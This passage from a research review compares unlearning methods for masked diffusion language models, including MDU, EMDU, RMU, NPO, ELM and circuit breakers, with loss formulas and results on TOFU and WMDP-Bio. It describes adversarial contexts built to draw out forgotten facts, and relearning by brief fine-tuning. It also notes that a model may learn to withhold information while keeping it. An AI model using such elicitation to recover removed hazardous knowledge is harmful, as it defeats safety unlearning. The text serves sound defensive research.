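| 128, 128 | 0.113 | 0.030 | 0.258 | 0.413 | 0.606 |

For LLaDA with MDU, shorter responses reveal somewhat more of the forgotten answers, but the number of steps has little effect at a length of 128. EMDU's forgetting is stable on both models, and on Dream its forget score is zero at all six settings. Changing the settings has the largest effect on knowledge that the model should have retained. With MDU, Dream's score on real authors falls from 0.413 to 0.081 when the sampler takes 32 steps instead of 128. Testing at only one setting could therefore make a method look either selective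 or destructive.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a model tends to reproduce forgotten information when the text around the target is informative, which fits the earlier prediction from image models. But if that text implies the answer, a model never trained on the fact might also fill it in, so the test needs such a model as a control, given the same contexts.

Their remedy trains two models against each other. One writes contexts meant to draw out the forgotten information, and reinforcement learning trains the other, the diffusion model, not to reproduce it. They report that this significantly improves unlearning, still works in contexts that weren't part of training, and preserves the model's general usefulness. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that MDU trains on randomly masked answers, while real generation passes through particular sequences of partly filled answers. The two-model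 approach addresses this weakness.

But the training rewards a model for not reproducing the information, and a model can achieve this by learning when to withhold it. In image models, similar training against attacks made the models good at resisting prompts but didn't show that the concept was gone. Garber and Tirer also didn't compare EMDU directly with this method, or test it with planted text on both sides of a gap.

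### The missing relearning test

Neither Lee and colleagues nor Garber and Tirer fine-tuned an unlearned model to see how quickly the facts returned. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) ran this test on Llama 2, an autoregressive model, by unlearning TOFU authors and then training the model on the forgotten answers again. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO rapidly recovered the answers. The paper's own method, DareU, slowed recovery, but a model retrained without those authors resisted relearning even better.

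That last comparison controls for fresh learning, so it suggests that gradient ascent and NPO leave some of the targeted knowledge in Llama 2. They may do the same when adapted to LLaDA. EMDU could do worse, because its empty answers are a simple behaviour that a few examples might reverse, much as brief training restored concepts to image models. But its training also acts on many partly masked versions of each answer, so it could do better.

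In *TimeROME-DLM*, Yao, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a weaker recovery test on a different method, which leaves the weights unchanged and adds a correction to the residual stream at every denoising step. When they placed the answer in the prompt just before the question, the edit weakened by about 8 nats (each nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability). This shows that the model can copy an answer it has just seen, but not that the original memory came back.

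### The first test of RMU

RMU is the method that pushes activations on forget text towards a random vector. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives its loss, which in this notation is

$$\lVert h^{(\ell)}_\theta(x_F)-c\,u\rVert^2+\beta\,\lVert h^{(\ell)}_\theta(x_R)-h^{(\ell)}_{\theta_0}(x_R)\rVert^2$$

Here $x_F$ is forget text, $x_R$ is retain text, and $\ell$ is the layer. The vector $u$ is the random direction, $c$ sets its length, and $\beta$ weights the term that protects the retain text.

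Neither MDU's nor EMDU's authors compared their method with RMU. Yao and colleagues did test an adapted version, Adaptive RMU, on six masked diffusion models. On LLaDA's base model, after fine-tuning on TOFU, the log-probabilities of answers changed as follows:

| Method | Change on forgotten facts | Change on retained facts |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | −3.4 | −0.4 |
| SimNPO | −7.1 | −2.0 |
| Adaptive RMU | −9.6 | −3.7 |
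| TimeROME-DLM, moderate | −6.3 | −5.5 |
| TimeROME-DLM, strongest | −83.2 | −54.3 |

Adaptive RMU is somewhat selective, since scores fall more than twice as much on forgotten facts as on retained ones. But Yao and colleagues give no error bars for this result, and the unedited model's score had a standard deviation of 3.9 between runs. Across the other five models, RMU lowered scores on the forgotten facts by 1.8 to 9.9 nats. The smallest drop was in Dream, which Yao and colleagues say hadn't memorised the TOFU facts to begin with.

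TimeROME-DLM's headline result is a loss of 83 nats on facts that the model should forget, but facts that it should keep also lose 54 nats. At the method's mildest setting, these losses are only 0.4 and 0.3 nats, respectively. Adaptive RMU is more selective, as measured by the ratio of the two losses.

RMU might also do better with more tuning. Yao and colleagues used gentler settings and stopped training early because they found that the usual learning rates for training-based methods made the models collapse. With these settings, NPO lowered the log-likelihood of forgotten answers by only 3.4 nats. Garber and Tirer's tuned NPO reduced LLaDA's average probability per token from 0.337 to 0.016, which would be about 61 nats for a 20-token answer. The models and procedures differ, but a gap this large suggests Yao and colleagues' comparison understates what the older methods can do.

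Another test in the paper seems closer to RMU's original purpose. On WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, accuracy fell from 65% to 41% with Adaptive RMU and to 36% with TimeROME-DLM. But the TimeROME-DLM edit contained only 40 facts about invented authors. If that edit lowered biology accuracy by 29 points, it damaged knowledge it wasn't meant to change. The drop with Adaptive RMU may also be unintended damage, as the paper doesn't make clear which text the model was trained to forget in this test.

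### What a hidden-state loss would have to cover

A masked diffusion model's activations for a given text depend on which tokens are masked, and an answer of 20 tokens can be masked in more than a million ways. A diffusion version of RMU would have to average its loss over them:

$$\mathbb E_{y_t}\sum_i\big\lVert h_{\theta,i}^{(\ell)}(x,y_t)-c\,u\big\rVert^2+\beta\,\mathbb E_{y'_t}\sum_i\big\lVert h_{\theta,i}^{(\ell)}(x',y'_t)-h_{\theta_0,i}^{(\ell)}(x',y'_t)\big\rVert^2$$

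Here $(x,y)$ is a question and answer to forget, $(x',y')$ is one to keep, and $i$ runs over the chosen positions.

Directly copying the autoregressive recipe would mean running the model on complete forget texts, with nothing masked. This would never train the activations at masked positions, where a model such as LLaDA forms its predictions. Because of Dream's one-position shift, its loss would also have to cover the position before each gap, which may hold a visible token.

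Sampling masking levels uniformly helps, but some masking patterns still come up much less often than others. For a 20-token answer, the fully masked state comes up in only one of 21 draws, even though every ordinary response starts there. The pattern that masks only one particular token comes up once in 420 draws. An attacker can choose that pattern every time, so the method could still fail on some patterns even if its average loss is low. Searching for the worst patterns during training, as Zhang and colleagues do with contexts, could reduce that risk.

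The activations also vary with the masking level. *Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) trained small probes on LLaDA's hidden states for machine-translation data, with 10%, 50% or 90% of tokens masked. The probes worked better at low masking levels. This is a reason to check a hidden-state loss separately at each level instead of relying on one average, although the experiment didn't test stored facts.

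Yao and colleagues provide more direct evidence about where facts become available. They corrupted the subject of a question with noise, then restored the original activations one layer and one denoising step at a time. In LLaDA's base model, restoring layers 8 to 19 early in an eight-step run did most to recover the correct answer. Yet applying their edit at only one early step reduced its effect from 83 nats to 32. The model can commit the answer at different steps, so an intervention at only the most informative step will often miss it.

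It is also hard to decide what the model should do when most of the answer is visible. A reader who sees "was born in Dhaka, the capital of ▢" can fill in "Bangladesh" without knowing anything about the author. If the loss scrambled activations in such cases too, it would damage the model's ability to infer words from context. The retain set therefore has to include partly masked texts whose visible words are enough to determine the missing one.

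### Circuit breakers and Erasure of Language Memory

Circuit breakers, which still appear to have no published test on a masked diffusion model, would face the same choices and one more. They penalise any remaining similarity between the new activation and the original one:

$$\max\!\big(0,\;\cos(h_{\theta,i},\,h_{\theta_0,i})\big)$$

The frozen model must receive the same masking pattern as the model being trained. Otherwise, part of the difference between their activations would come from the masks. RMU doesn't have this problem on forget text because its target there is a fixed vector.

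The sampler could also weaken either method. Scrambled activations will probably produce uncertain predictions, and a sampler that commits the most confident tokens first would leave those positions until last, when more of the answer is unmasked than at any earlier step. If the loss works well on heavily masked answers but poorly on nearly complete ones, the sampler would tend to fill those positions when the method is least effective.

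For removing a whole subject instead of a list of answers, the closest autoregressive counterpart to MDU is Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues introduced in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024). Like Erased Stable Diffusion, it uses the model's own judgement of whether some content belongs to a concept. It compares the model's predictions in two contexts, one that suggests expertise in the subject ($c_+$) and one that suggests a lack of it ($c_-$), and trains towards

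$$\log P(a)+\eta\,\big[\log P(a\mid c_-)-\log P(a\mid c_+)\big]$$

up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose a model gives two words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which become 0.9 and 0.1 in the expert context and 0.5 and 0.5 in the novice one. With $\eta=1$, the new target is about 0.31 and 0.69, so the expert's word becomes the less likely of the two.

A masked diffusion model can make all three predictions at every masked position, so the formula would carry over easily. The difficulty is again the visible part of the answer. If half of an expert explanation is already visible, the novice context may have little effect on the remaining words, and the two predictions would nearly cancel. Garber and Tirer's remedy, hiding the whole answer from the frozen model, would restore the contrast. But the target would then no longer depend on the visible text, and that dependence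 matters much more for a long technical text than for a one-sentence answer about an author.

ELM also makes its changes through small updates to early layers. Yao and colleagues traced facts in LLaDA to a band of layers that extends into the middle of the network, so the choice of layers would need to be checked again for diffusion models. WMDP would be a useful test because both ELM and RMU already have results on it for autoregressive models. An unlearned diffusion model could be tested on the same questions in their usual form and then as gaps to fill in technical text, before and after brief relearning.
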